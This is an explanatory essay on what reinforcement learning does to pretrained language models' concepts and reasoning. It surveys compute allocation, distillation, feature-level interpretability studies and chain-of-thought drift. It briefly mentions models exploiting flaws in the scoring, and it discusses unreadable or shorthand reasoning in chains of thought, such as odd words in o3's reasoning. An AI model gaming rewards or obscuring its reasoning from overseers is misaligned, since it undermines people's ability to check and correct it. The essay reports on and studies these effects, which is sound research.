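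A stronger objection is that one score can change the probability of every token in an attempt. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, show that some kinds of reinforcement learning amount to predicting the model's own successful attempts. If π(y | x) is the probability of attempt y at task x, training minimizes

L = −E[log π(y | x)],

where the average runs over successful attempts only. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each of the four gets a weight of 4 and the others get 0. Apart from the weights, the model learns from a successful attempt as it would from text that a person had written.

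By the same formula, little of this text is new to the model. If the model succeeds with probability p, keeping only the successful attempts raises the probability of each from π to π/p, a difference of log₂(1/p) bits. For p = 1/4, that is 2 bits for the whole attempt, whether it is 100 or 100,000 tokens long, and everything else in the attempt came from the model itself.

Even so, a few bits can have large effects on behavior. If a model can already solve a problem in two ways, a small amount of information is enough to make it use one of them more often, and these effects can add up over millions of attempts. The number of bits limits how much a model can learn from the scores, but not how much its behavior or internal features change.

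Song and colleagues' method also makes it easy to combine reinforcement learning with other data. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of text and 510 million tokens of automatically generated puzzle solutions. Training on the solutions both at the end of pretraining and during reinforcement learning gave better results for the same compute than keeping the stages separate. Developers could keep training on human text during reinforcement learning in the same way.

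### Dividing a fixed budget

Two analyses from 2026 examine how best to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Both find that the best share for reinforcement learning grows at first as the budget increases, but their results differ on whether it keeps growing.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess because small chess models take little compute to train and a program can check every move. They pretrained models on games between people, fine-tuned them on generated examples of reasoning written in chess moves, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of the training budget for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

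That result counts only puzzles solved on the first attempt. When at least one correct answer in 16 attempts was enough, reinforcement learning brought smaller gains, and larger models often benefited more from additional pretraining.

Shen and colleagues also found that pretraining makes later reinforcement learning more effective. Over the range they studied, performance after spending compute C on reinforcement learning approximately follows

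R(C) = R₀ + B (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀),

where R₀ is the performance at a reference amount C₀. Every tenfold increase in C adds the same amount B, and B itself grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. If B is 5 points for one model, a longer-pretrained model might gain 6 or 7 from the same increase. The same pattern appeared in a language model with 1 billion parameters that Shen and colleagues trained on mathematical text.

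*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux et al., 2026) uses a simplified mathematical model of training in three stages. In pretraining, a linear network learns to compress its inputs. In supervised fine-tuning, a second network learns to make decisions from the compressed inputs, using a label for each decision, though some labels are wrong. In reinforcement learning, the second network gets a reward only if all T decisions in a row are correct. If each decision is correct with probability P, the chance of a reward is Pᵀ. With six decisions, a network that guesses and is right half the time gets a reward in 1.6% of attempts, while one that is right 80% of the time gets it in 26%. Reinforcement learning is therefore slow until supervised fine-tuning has made the network fairly accurate.

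In this model, the best way to split the budget gives pretraining the largest share. Reinforcement learning's share first rises and then falls, because additional fine-tuning improves the accuracy that reinforcement learning eventually reaches. More label errors make reinforcement learning relatively more valuable.

Different treatments of supervised fine-tuning may explain much of the disagreement. Shen and colleagues used a fixed recipe for it, so additional compute could only go to pretraining or reinforcement learning. In Patel and colleagues' model, fine-tuning draws on the same compute budget as the other two. But their model doesn't include the cost of obtaining labels, and in practice correct step-by-step solutions to hard problems are expensive. Including that cost would favor reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to check the result.

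Shen and colleagues' largest pretraining run used 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 100,000 times fewer than the estimate for MiMo, so the best share could still fall at larger budgets. Patel and colleagues' model can cover any budget, but it consists of linear networks whose pretrained part stays fixed after pretraining. Neither analysis can establish the best share for a frontier model, and neither measures how human-like the resulting concepts are.

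Reinforcement learning can even be a reason to use more text. A smaller model needs less compute to generate attempts, and training it on more text can make up for its size. The Chinchilla scaling law gives a common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, a Dwarkesh Podcast lecture by the chip designer Reiner Pope, raises the possibility that models now train on 100 times the Chinchilla amount because of reinforcement learning. MiMo-V2.6-Pro trained on about 36 times the Chinchilla amount, counting only active parameters.

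### Human text at one remove

Some of the text that models learn to predict is synthetic data, which other models generate. A model may rephrase a web page, write a new task or answer a question, and another model then learns from the result. The first model learned its words from people, so the human categories in those words can survive in the synthetic text, but they may become less varied.

Suppose, for example, that a model continues "she poured the coffee into her" with "mug" at a probability of 0.3 and "cup" at 0.6. If it samples with these probabilities, it uses "mug" half as often as "cup", as people do in this example. Developers often make models favor more likely words. One common setting squares the odds, so "mug" becomes a quarter as common as "cup". If a second model learns from this text and writes with the same setting, the ratio falls to one in sixteen. A later model has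 much less evidence about when people say "mug".

Synthetic text can also introduce errors, as when GPT-4 put objects on the wrong side in LLaVA's training text. But it can contain information that isn't in any human text. If a model writes 16 programs and the developer keeps only those that run correctly, the selection reflects how computers behave as well as what people have written about them.

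Models also help produce the tasks for reinforcement learning. Cursor uses earlier versions of Composer to set up the programming environments in which the new model trains and to check that those environments run. People, however, wrote most of the software that such environments typically contain.

In distillation, one model learns to imitate another. Lambert describes a 2026 recipe in which developers train several specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and use them as teachers for one final model, the student. An earlier MiMo model introduced the method, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra also use it. The student produces the text, and the teacher's probabilities provide a target at every token. The student therefore gets about as many corrections per token as it would in pretraining, even for skills the teacher learned from one score per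 attempt. It can pick up human concepts the teacher learned from text, along with any changes reinforcement learning made to them.

Distillation also happens between companies. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude. At a generous 2,000 tokens each, they would total 26 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of MiMo-V2.6-Pro's pretraining data. But a developer can use them in post-training, where much smaller amounts of data have visible effects. Denain and Wu also mention that Z.ai's model GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, which could come from distillation or from text by Claude on the web. Web text is no longer purely human, and a developer can't always tell which parts a model wrote.

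### Images and sound that come with words

Images, video and sound are another possible source of concepts that don't come from language. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 27 trillion tokens of text and then on 3 trillion tokens of mixed data, so at most 10% of its pretraining tokens were not text. The smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash was trained on 26 trillion tokens of text and then on 22 trillion of mixed data, so its maximum is 46%. The true shares may be lower because the mixed data can also include text.

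Much of the non-text data comes with language, such as the captions and conversations in Xiaomi's image data. Data for locating objects typically pairs a phrase with a region of the image. The audio data alternates speech and text, pairs speech with a transcript, or pairs sounds with a written description. A model that learns to describe a recording as "a dog barking" learns the human category together with the sound. Speech is also human language, even without a transcript.

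The audio tokenizer, which converts sound into tokens before the main model processes it, learned from 20 million hours of speech, music and other recordings. Its tokens have to capture differences that people have no words for, such as small variations in a voice or an instrument. The main model can then learn from those differences, but training on transcripts and descriptions mostly rewards it for using the differences that people put into words.

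Flash's 46% limit is therefore not the share of its pretraining done without language. That share would include only recordings with no caption, transcript or question attached, from which the model had to predict the images or sounds themselves.

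## What does reinforcement learning change inside a pretrained language model?

The scores in reinforcement learning carry little information per attempt, but even that could reshape a model's concepts. Researchers have therefore compared models' weights and activations before and after training. In small open models, the changes are mostly modest, and many affect how the model presents its answers. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can create concepts that pretraining did not, partly because the usual methods could easily miss new concepts.

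### What one update does

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of attempts that scored above average and lowers the probability of the others. In an idealized model, each attempt i has its own adjustable number zᵢ, from which a softmax computes its probability πᵢ. If the attempt's score is rᵢ and the average score is r̄, the expected change is

Δzᵢ = η πᵢ (rᵢ − r̄),

where η is the learning rate.

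Suppose a model solves a word problem with an equation in 20% of its attempts, solves it by trial and error in 5%, and fails in the other 75%. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average. The update is 0.20 × 0.75 × η = 0.15η for the equation and 0.05 × 0.75 × η = 0.0375η for trial and error. Both methods are correct, but training strengthens the equation four times as much because the model uses it four times as often.

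*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) describes a related effect in real networks. The vectors that a language model computes for different texts often point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. An update that rewards a token in one text therefore tends to raise that token's probability in other texts too. Because the model generated the rewarded token itself, this makes its already likely outputs even more likely.

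Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π₀. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, explain that it protects the model's fluency and makes it harder to exploit flaws in the scoring. Training then maximizes

E[r(y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀), with KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)].

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every attempt y the same probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal model gives each attempt a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ). For λ = 0.5, the probability of using the equation rises from 20% to 57% and that of using trial and error rises from 5% to 14%, so their ratio stays four to one. An attempt that the starting model would never make keeps a probability of zero.

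### Why it forgets less than fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model even without the penalty. In the example, the nearest model that always succeeds drops the failures and uses the equation 80% of the time. Its KL divergence from the starting model is 2 bits, as calculated earlier for a success rate of one in four. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers of a teacher who always uses trial and error would move the model toward one that is log₂(1/0.05) = 4.3 bits away from the starting model.

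*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that how much a model loses of its earlier skills depends on its KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an R² of 0.96 for this relationship. In a test on science questions, two methods that trained the model on its own attempts caused less drift from the starting model, at the same accuracy, than two that used fixed data. Only one method in each pair also trained on bad answers, so the source of the data mattered more than the use of bad answers.

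*Retaining by Doing* (2025) used simple bell curves to compare how much supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning forget. Reinforcement learning forgot less when the starting distribution had several peaks, which is arguably closer to a language model with many skills, though fine-tuning could forget less when there was a single peak. The advantage for reinforcement learning is somewhat surprising. Supervised fine-tuning penalizes a model for missing any of the target answers, whereas reinforcement learning can reward a model that gives only a few good ones, so one might expect reinforcement learning to erase old skills more readily.

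A model that distinguishes mugs from cups before training on mathematics therefore has a good chance of keeping the distinction. However, these studies tested skills, and a model could keep its skills while reorganizing the concepts behind them.

### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of a model's weights. The changed weights were spread over nearly all of the network's matrices. Training only these weights gave almost the same model as training all of them. They suspect that so few weights change mainly because the model trains on text close to what it would write itself, and found that the penalty for drifting from the original model had little effect.

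The exact percentages partly reflect rounding. Models commonly store weights in a format called bfloat16, which keeps only two to three significant digits. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) points out that a stored weight changes only if the update is at least about half the gap to the next number the format can represent. For a weight of 0.02, half the gap is 0.00006. Common optimizers move a weight by roughly the learning rate per step. At a rate of 0.000001, which is typical of reinforcement learning, changing the stored value would take about 60 steps in the same direction. At 0.00005, a rate used for supervised fine-tuning, it would take two.

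*The Path Not Taken* argues that rounding exaggerates a real difference between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning changed fewer of the weights that contribute most to a matrix's main directions than chance would predict, and fine-tuning did not show this pattern. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning changed fewer weights than fine-tuning. Different fine-tuning runs moved the weights in partly shared directions, while different reinforcement learning runs did not.

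We can learn little about a model's concepts by counting the weights that changed, because a small change can have a large effect on behavior. Qwen3-8B, for example, can reason at length before answering or answer directly. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studied a version trained with reinforcement learning in its direct mode and multiplied the change in its weights by various factors. The model then began writing the marker that normally ends its reasoning, at about the same place as in its reasoning mode. The large factors took the model far outside the range it had trained in, but the result suggests that training had moved it toward something it could already do.

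### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

Separate sparse autoencoders for two models produce two unrelated lists of features. A crosscoder instead produces one list for both. It takes the activations a⁽⁰⁾ of the original model and a⁽¹⁾ of the trained model for the same token, and computes

f = ReLU(E₀a⁽⁰⁾ + E₁a⁽¹⁾ + b).

It then reconstructs each model's activations from the shared features f, using a separate matrix for each model. Each feature k has one column in each matrix, d₀ₖ for the original model and d₁ₖ for the trained one. How far the feature belongs to the trained model is

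NRNₖ = ‖d₁ₖ‖ / (‖d₀ₖ‖ + ‖d₁ₖ‖),

where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values in the column. If the sums are 0.2 for the original model and 1.8 for the trained one, the score is 0.9, so the feature is almost unique to the trained model. A score of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally strongly. It doesn't guarantee that the feature points in the same direction in both.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used this measure to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B both ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned from correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B. In reinforcement learning, the models made eight attempts at each problem and were scored on their final answers, without a drift penalty. The table gives percent accuracy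 on one mathematics test and two general knowledge tests.

| Model | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 |
| after fine-tuning | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| after reinforcement learning | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
| after fine-tuning | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| after reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |

Fine-tuning created many features with scores above 0.8, some close to 1, and nearly eliminated others that the original model had used. With reinforcement learning, few features appeared or nearly disappeared. In both cases, most features scored about 0.5. A crosscoder trained on all three models at once showed the same pattern, as did a repeat of the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

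Shi and colleagues also compared fine-tuning and reinforcement learning over time by listing the 50 features most specific to the trained model at five points during training. Many early features stayed on the list during fine-tuning, but during reinforcement learning, successive lists had almost nothing in common until near the end. This could mean that new features keep forming and fading during reinforcement learning. But when few features are clearly specific to the trained model, small random differences can also determine which 50 rank highest, especially since each point had its own crosscoder.

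Several other aspects of the study make the contrast hard to interpret. The learning rate was 50 times higher for fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning, so part of the difference may come from the size of the updates. The text used to train the crosscoders included many solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which may resemble the teacher's style more than that of the model trained on its own attempts. The crosscoder's loss may also have made the number of unique features too high. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that with a similar loss, most features that seemed unique to a chat model were not. Shi and colleagues used the same loss for both kinds of training, so it probably can't explain the whole contrast.

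### Features behind the gains on other tasks

Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, which is what guessing among five options would give. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, it scored 50.5%. Those problems can't have taught it much common sense, so the improvement suggests that it already had knowledge it wasn't using.

Shi and colleagues looked for features behind such gains. They took questions that the original model got wrong and the trained one got right, and kept the features that were more active in the trained model across five tests. This left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one. When these features were set to zero, the trained models failed on 14% to 46% of the selected questions. When the features were strengthened in the original models, those models answered 12.5% to 56% of the questions correctly.

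These figures overstate the effect, because the original model had answered every selected question incorrectly. Any disturbance that made it choose at random would correct about a quarter of its answers to four-option questions. On PIQA, a two-option test that Shi and colleagues hadn't used to select the features, random choices would correct half, while strengthening the features corrected 28% and 33%. The larger gains on other tests are better evidence, but confirming them would require a comparison with randomly chosen features.

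Reinforcement learning can also produce a feature with a clear function. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) traced a model's learned tool use to one feature found only in the model after reinforcement learning. However, its crosscoder reserves part of the feature list for each model, which guarantees that some features will belong to only one model.

### One dictionary for the whole run

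Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed the same features through training. They saved 13 versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct over 600 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, pooled the activations from all of them, and trained a single sparse autoencoder. Its 12,288 features keep the same directions throughout, so the change in feature f between the start and the final step T is simply the difference in its average activation,

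Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0).

Only about ten features changed substantially. The ones that grew respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. The ones that shrank include features for connecting phrases and for the objects and units in a problem. The largest change was almost five times as big in layer 27, near the output, as in layer 6. About 86% of the total growth came in the first 50 training steps.

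Du and colleagues then took the features that had grown and added their directions to the original model's activations, a technique known as steering. The reward required a correct answer inside a particular wrapper, such as a box, so they scored correctness with and without the wrapper. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Correct, in wrapper | Correct, any format | Wrapper used |
|---|---|---|---|
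| Original | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Original with steering | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Du and colleagues conclude that steering recovers about 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning. In this table, steering recovers slightly more than the full gain, but the gain comes mostly from using the wrapper. In one of their examples, the original model correctly calculates that the answer is 7 but leaves out the wrapper, while the trained model does essentially the same arithmetic and adds it. The reported uncertainties imply a test of about 120 problems. When format is ignored, the original model solved 33, the trained model 37 and the steered model 40, and differences this small could be due to chance.

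The 80% figure is therefore evidence that a few features control how this model formats its answers, not that they account for 80% of what reinforcement learning can teach. When Du and colleagues trained the model for 2,000 more steps, its accuracy regardless of answer format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve its mathematics somewhat.

Arithmetic seems to depend on a different set of features from formatting. Removing the arithmetic features lowered the trained model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features had almost no effect. But activating the arithmetic features in the original model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 percentage points that training had added. These features stay active while the trained model writes but fade in the original model, so reinforcement learning may have taught the model to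 sustain a computation it could already start.

Two smaller studies support the same conclusion. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 stages of reinforcement learning on grade-school arithmetic. The model's internal representation of errors in its reasoning stayed the same, and the only detectable change was at the final answer. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on tic-tac-toe. Reinforcement learning didn't add or remove information about the game's concepts, but it changed which features dominated in the middle layers.

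### Could a fixed dictionary find a new concept?

A dictionary trained only on the original model would have no feature for a concept that appeared later. Du and colleagues avoid this problem by including activations from every stage, so in principle a new concept can get its own feature. In practice the concept would have to be common, because training mainly rewards good reconstruction and so favors more common features. A concept that appears only in the last 3 of 13 versions, and on one input in a thousand, would be present in 0.023% of the activations. The autoencoder uses 32 of its 12,288 features at a time, so an average feature is active in 0.26% of the activations, about 11 times as often.

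A new concept might also show up as a combination of old ones. The dictionary has eight times as many directions as the activations have dimensions (1,536), so it can approximate a new direction by combining several existing features. The measurements would then show a few existing features growing, much as they do now.

The dictionary also misses much of what the model represents, since its features leave about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained at the start and 54% at the end. Du and colleagues measured change at the last token of the problem, before the model had written any of its solution, so a concept that the model uses only in the middle of a long calculation would be easy to miss. They designed an artificial test with known features to find out whether reinforcement learning can create new ones, but they report no results from it. Their study therefore shows which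 common features changed, but it doesn't rule out that new ones appeared.

### Fewer dominant directions

Another approach is to measure how many directions a model's activations use, without naming any of them. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, calculate the effective rank

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th main direction. With four equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one direction has 70% of the variance and three have 10% each, it falls to 2.6.

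They applied the measure to Tülu 3.1, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama-3.1-8B in three stages. Effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and again during direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two given answers. It fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

A lower rank doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost concepts. In the example, the rank falls from 4 to 2.6 if one direction grows while the other three stay the same. Li and colleagues' tests on other models show that the largest directions can matter little for accuracy. Removing the ten largest from Pythia-1B changed its score on SciQ from 83.8% to 84.9%. Keeping only those ten lowered it to 22.5%, about the level of guessing. Much of the useful information was in directions that hardly affect the rank.

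The change in rank coincided with a change in performance on AMC-23, a set of competition problems. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, Tülu 3.1 was more likely than before to solve a problem within 16 attempts, but less likely to solve it within 256. Before those steps, the model had already been through the first two stages of post-training, so the result doesn't show that the purely pretrained model would have done better.

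These success rates come from 512 attempts per problem. If c of them are correct, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one correct attempt is

pass@k = 1 − C(512 − c, k) / C(512, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A problem that the model solved only twice in 512 attempts gets 6% for k = 16 but 75% for k = 256. The score at 256 attempts therefore depends heavily on rare successes. Some of them may be luck. If an answer is a whole number between 0 and 999, random guesses would include it 23% of the time in 256 attempts.

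### New abilities or better use of old ones?

The same measure is central to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared several model families before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original models solved more when both had 256 attempts. The paper concludes that all the reasoning paths of the trained models were already present in the original ones.

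Du and colleagues took 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. A few worked examples in the prompt also raised a pretrained model's score on grade-school problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% after reinforcement learning. But on the harder MATH-500 problems, examples raised the score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning, which raised it to 61.4%.

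Reinforcement learning with random rewards on a narrow set of prompts strengthens whatever a model already tends to write. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on 100 mathematics prompts, and its accuracy improved because what it already tended to write happened to be right. The same procedure lowered OLMo 3's accuracy on grade-school problems from 86% to about 32%.

Several studies have objected that a trained model can have new abilities even if it solves fewer problems in total than the original model when each gets 256 attempts per problem. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable during training, but more stopped being solvable. When training was limited to problems that the original model had failed in all eight attempts, the trained model's total on difficult tests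 rose above the original's.

*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that a vision-language model never solved mazes with at least five steps and two turns, even in 512 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it succeeded in about 10% of mazes with two turns.

Training can give a model a new ability by making the skills it already has more reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains that longer solutions are harder because, as in Patel and colleagues' model, every additional step lowers the chance of success. If training on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step from 50% to 90%, the chance of getting all 20 steps of a longer problem right rises from about one in a million to 12%. The model can then solve the longer problem some of the time without having learned a new concept. This may also explain the maze results. Since a new ability doesn't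 require a new concept, the dispute over abilities can't settle the question about concepts.

The kind of reward also affects how much a model improves with training. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition problem, which it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the final answer raised the success rate to 10.2%. When another model also gave credit for reaching any of five intermediate results, the rate rose to 92.2%, and some solutions combined the steps in ways the researchers hadn't shown the model. But the original model could already solve the problem occasionally. A version first trained to avoid the answer stayed at 0% with either reward, although it learned some of the intermediate steps.

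People, or models trained on human text, usually decide which intermediate steps to reward. So although detailed rewards can move a model further from where it started, they may also move it toward human concepts.

The effect of reinforcement learning could also depend on how long training lasts. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that reinforcement learning first concentrates on solutions the model already favors, and only later raises the probability of rare ones. Du and colleagues cite *ProRL*, which reports that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve. Their own run of 2,000 steps is consistent with this, but they measured accuracy without checking whether the model could already have solved the additional problems before training.

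### From small runs to the frontier

The training runs in these experiments are tiny compared with those of the largest developers. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, a model made eight attempts at each of 47,000 problems, with at most 16,000 tokens per attempt. That is at most 6 billion tokens, about as many as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro generated in two steps of its reinforcement learning. Generating these tokens and training the 4-billion-parameter model on them takes at most about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. The estimate for MiMo was more than 2,000 times as high, and the largest American developers probably use far more computation than Xiaomi.

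Some of the findings depend on the small scale, and the 80% figure probably doesn't apply to frontier training. Du and colleagues' original model used the required wrapper in only 9% of its answers, so it had a lot to gain from learning to use it. A frontier model has usually been fine-tuned extensively before reinforcement learning begins and would gain much less this way. Du and colleagues saw similar formatting features grow in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their tests of whether these features caused the gains were inconclusive at those sizes.

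The preference for familiar solutions should carry over better, because it follows from the update itself. But each update favors what the current model tends to do, and after thousands of updates that model may no longer resemble the original. A drift penalty limits this only if developers use one and keep comparing the model with the same starting point. AlphaZero, which also learned from its own attempts with the help of a search, began with random weights and ended with chess concepts that grandmasters found unnatural. Learning from one's own attempts therefore doesn't guarantee human concepts, and language models keep them after short runs largely because they start with them.

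Frontier tasks also differ from mathematics problems because they put the model in situations that its own text would never have produced. An agent that works on a program for an hour, for example, receives error messages, test results and the contents of files. Training on thousands of such tasks could strengthen a distinction that helps with them, even if people rarely put it into words. Such a distinction is unlikely to appear in short training runs on school mathematics.

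The evidence that most features survive reinforcement learning is fairly good for small models and short runs, because studies of weights, features and forgetting all support it, but it is weak for frontier models. A better test would apply one crosscoder or dictionary to many stages of a long run, including the text the model writes while using tools, and would give people and the model the same odd-one-out questions at each stage. Studdiford and colleagues came closest to the second part of this test. They found that reinforcement learning changed agreement with people less than earlier post-training did, but they compared only the models' answers.

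## Does reinforcement learning make a model's reasoning or concepts less human?

Reinforcement learning can change either a model's writing or its concepts without changing the other. Most current language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model working out how many mugs fit on a shelf could mix Chinese and English in its steps, yet still separate mugs from cups exactly as people do. It could also write flawless English after its concepts had shifted, like a speaker who uses the word "elm" correctly but can't tell an elm from a beech. Researchers have much more evidence about the writing than about the concepts.

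### Why rewarding the answer leaves the wording free

The best-known case of drifting language is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from a pretrained model using only reinforcement learning. According to DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company rewarded the model for correct final answers and for placing its reasoning between the required markers. It skipped fine-tuning on human examples because it thought human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover. On AIME 2024, a high school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

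R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question. An attempt with reward rᵢ gets the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

and training adjusts the probability of every token in the attempt according to this one number. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each success then scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If 8 of the attempts mix languages, and 2 of those 8 succeed, the scores of the mixed attempts add up to zero, so training neither favors nor discourages mixing. If 3 of the 8 mixed attempts succeed and only 1 of the other 8 does, the mixed attempts add up to 2.3 and the others to −2.3. Training then favors mixing, even if the difference was luck. Over many questions luck averages out, but a small real advantage accumulates.

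R1-Zero's training weakly penalized the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself, but DeepSeek replaced that version with the latest one every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the drift without limiting how far the model could move over the 10,400 training steps.

### Mixed languages and the price of consistency

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes combined English and Chinese. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, looked for the stage of training that causes such mixing. The table shows the percentage of 500 Chinese-language mathematics problems on which each model switched languages at least once.

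| Training | Qwen models | DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 14.8 | 32.2 |
| With fine-tuning and human preferences | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| With verifiable rewards | 77.4 (QwQ-32B-Preview) | 10.9 (R1-Zero) |
| With verifiable rewards, later model | 29.2 (QwQ-32B) | 27.1 (R1) |

Li and colleagues disregard the pretrained DeepSeek model because it often rambled. They conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards triggers language mixing. The Qwen models fit this conclusion well. However, R1-Zero switched languages less often than R1, even though only R1 was rewarded for keeping to one language. This contradicts DeepSeek's own account, perhaps because Li and colleagues always took the model's most likely token. Their better evidence comes from following a smaller model through training. It mixed languages more as training went on, and its mixed-language attempts succeeded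 more often than its other attempts at the same problems.

Most of the switches went from Chinese to English. QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages on only 0.6% of English problems. It often switched to English for technical terms or for brevity, since "undefined" takes one token and its Chinese equivalents take two. Bilingual people switch for similar reasons, so this kind of mixing does not depart from human language.

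When Li and colleagues blocked English tokens, QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on the Chinese problems but rose on problems from China's college entrance exam. Blocking removes words that this model had learned to rely on, so neither result shows how well a model would do if it had learned to stay in Chinese from the start.

DeepSeek tested that more directly. For R1, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. Suppose all 16 attempts at an easy problem are correct, but half are entirely in the target language and the other half only 80%. Their rewards are 2.0 and 1.8, with a mean of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so their scores are +1 and −1. On such problems, training acts only on the language. In a trial with a 7-billion-parameter model, the added reward kept the language consistent; without it, consistency gradually declined. Mathematics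 performance was comparable and coding performance slightly lower. Judging by this one small model, keeping reasoning readable reduces performance only slightly.

R1's readability also came from human editing. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that before reinforcement learning, R1 learned from example solutions that included R1-Zero's reasoning, which human annotators had filtered and corrected.

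### Shorthand, residue or sampling

Some models use words oddly even within one language. The LessWrong post *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* mentions odd uses of "vantage", "marinade" and "watchers" in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Such words could be a useful private shorthand, harmless leftovers that the reward never removed, or an effect of how developers sample attempts during training. Deleting them should lower accuracy if they are shorthand, but make little difference in the other two cases.

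The post describes experiments with two small models, mostly on school mathematics. When the smaller model was trained at a high sampling temperature of 1.5 with a small bonus for unpredictable text, it wrote more and more nonsense, including the words "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", while its accuracy stayed the same or rose. It wrote little or no nonsense at a temperature of 1.3 or without the bonus.

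Temperature matters so much because raising it can make irrelevant tokens far more common. An increase from 1 to 1.5 raises each token's odds relative to the most likely token to the power of two thirds. Suppose 100,000 irrelevant tokens are each a billionth as likely as the most likely one. At a temperature of 1, about one sampled token in 10,000 is irrelevant. At 1.5, each is a millionth as likely, and about one sampled token in 11 is irrelevant. Many correct attempts then contain irrelevant tokens, and training rewards those tokens along with the rest.

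Sampling and residue can also combine to produce nonsense. After longer training at a temperature of 1.5 on a larger set of problems, the model wrote some nonsense even at a temperature of 1. It could still answer correctly, and the steps needed for the answer remained readable among the stray words.

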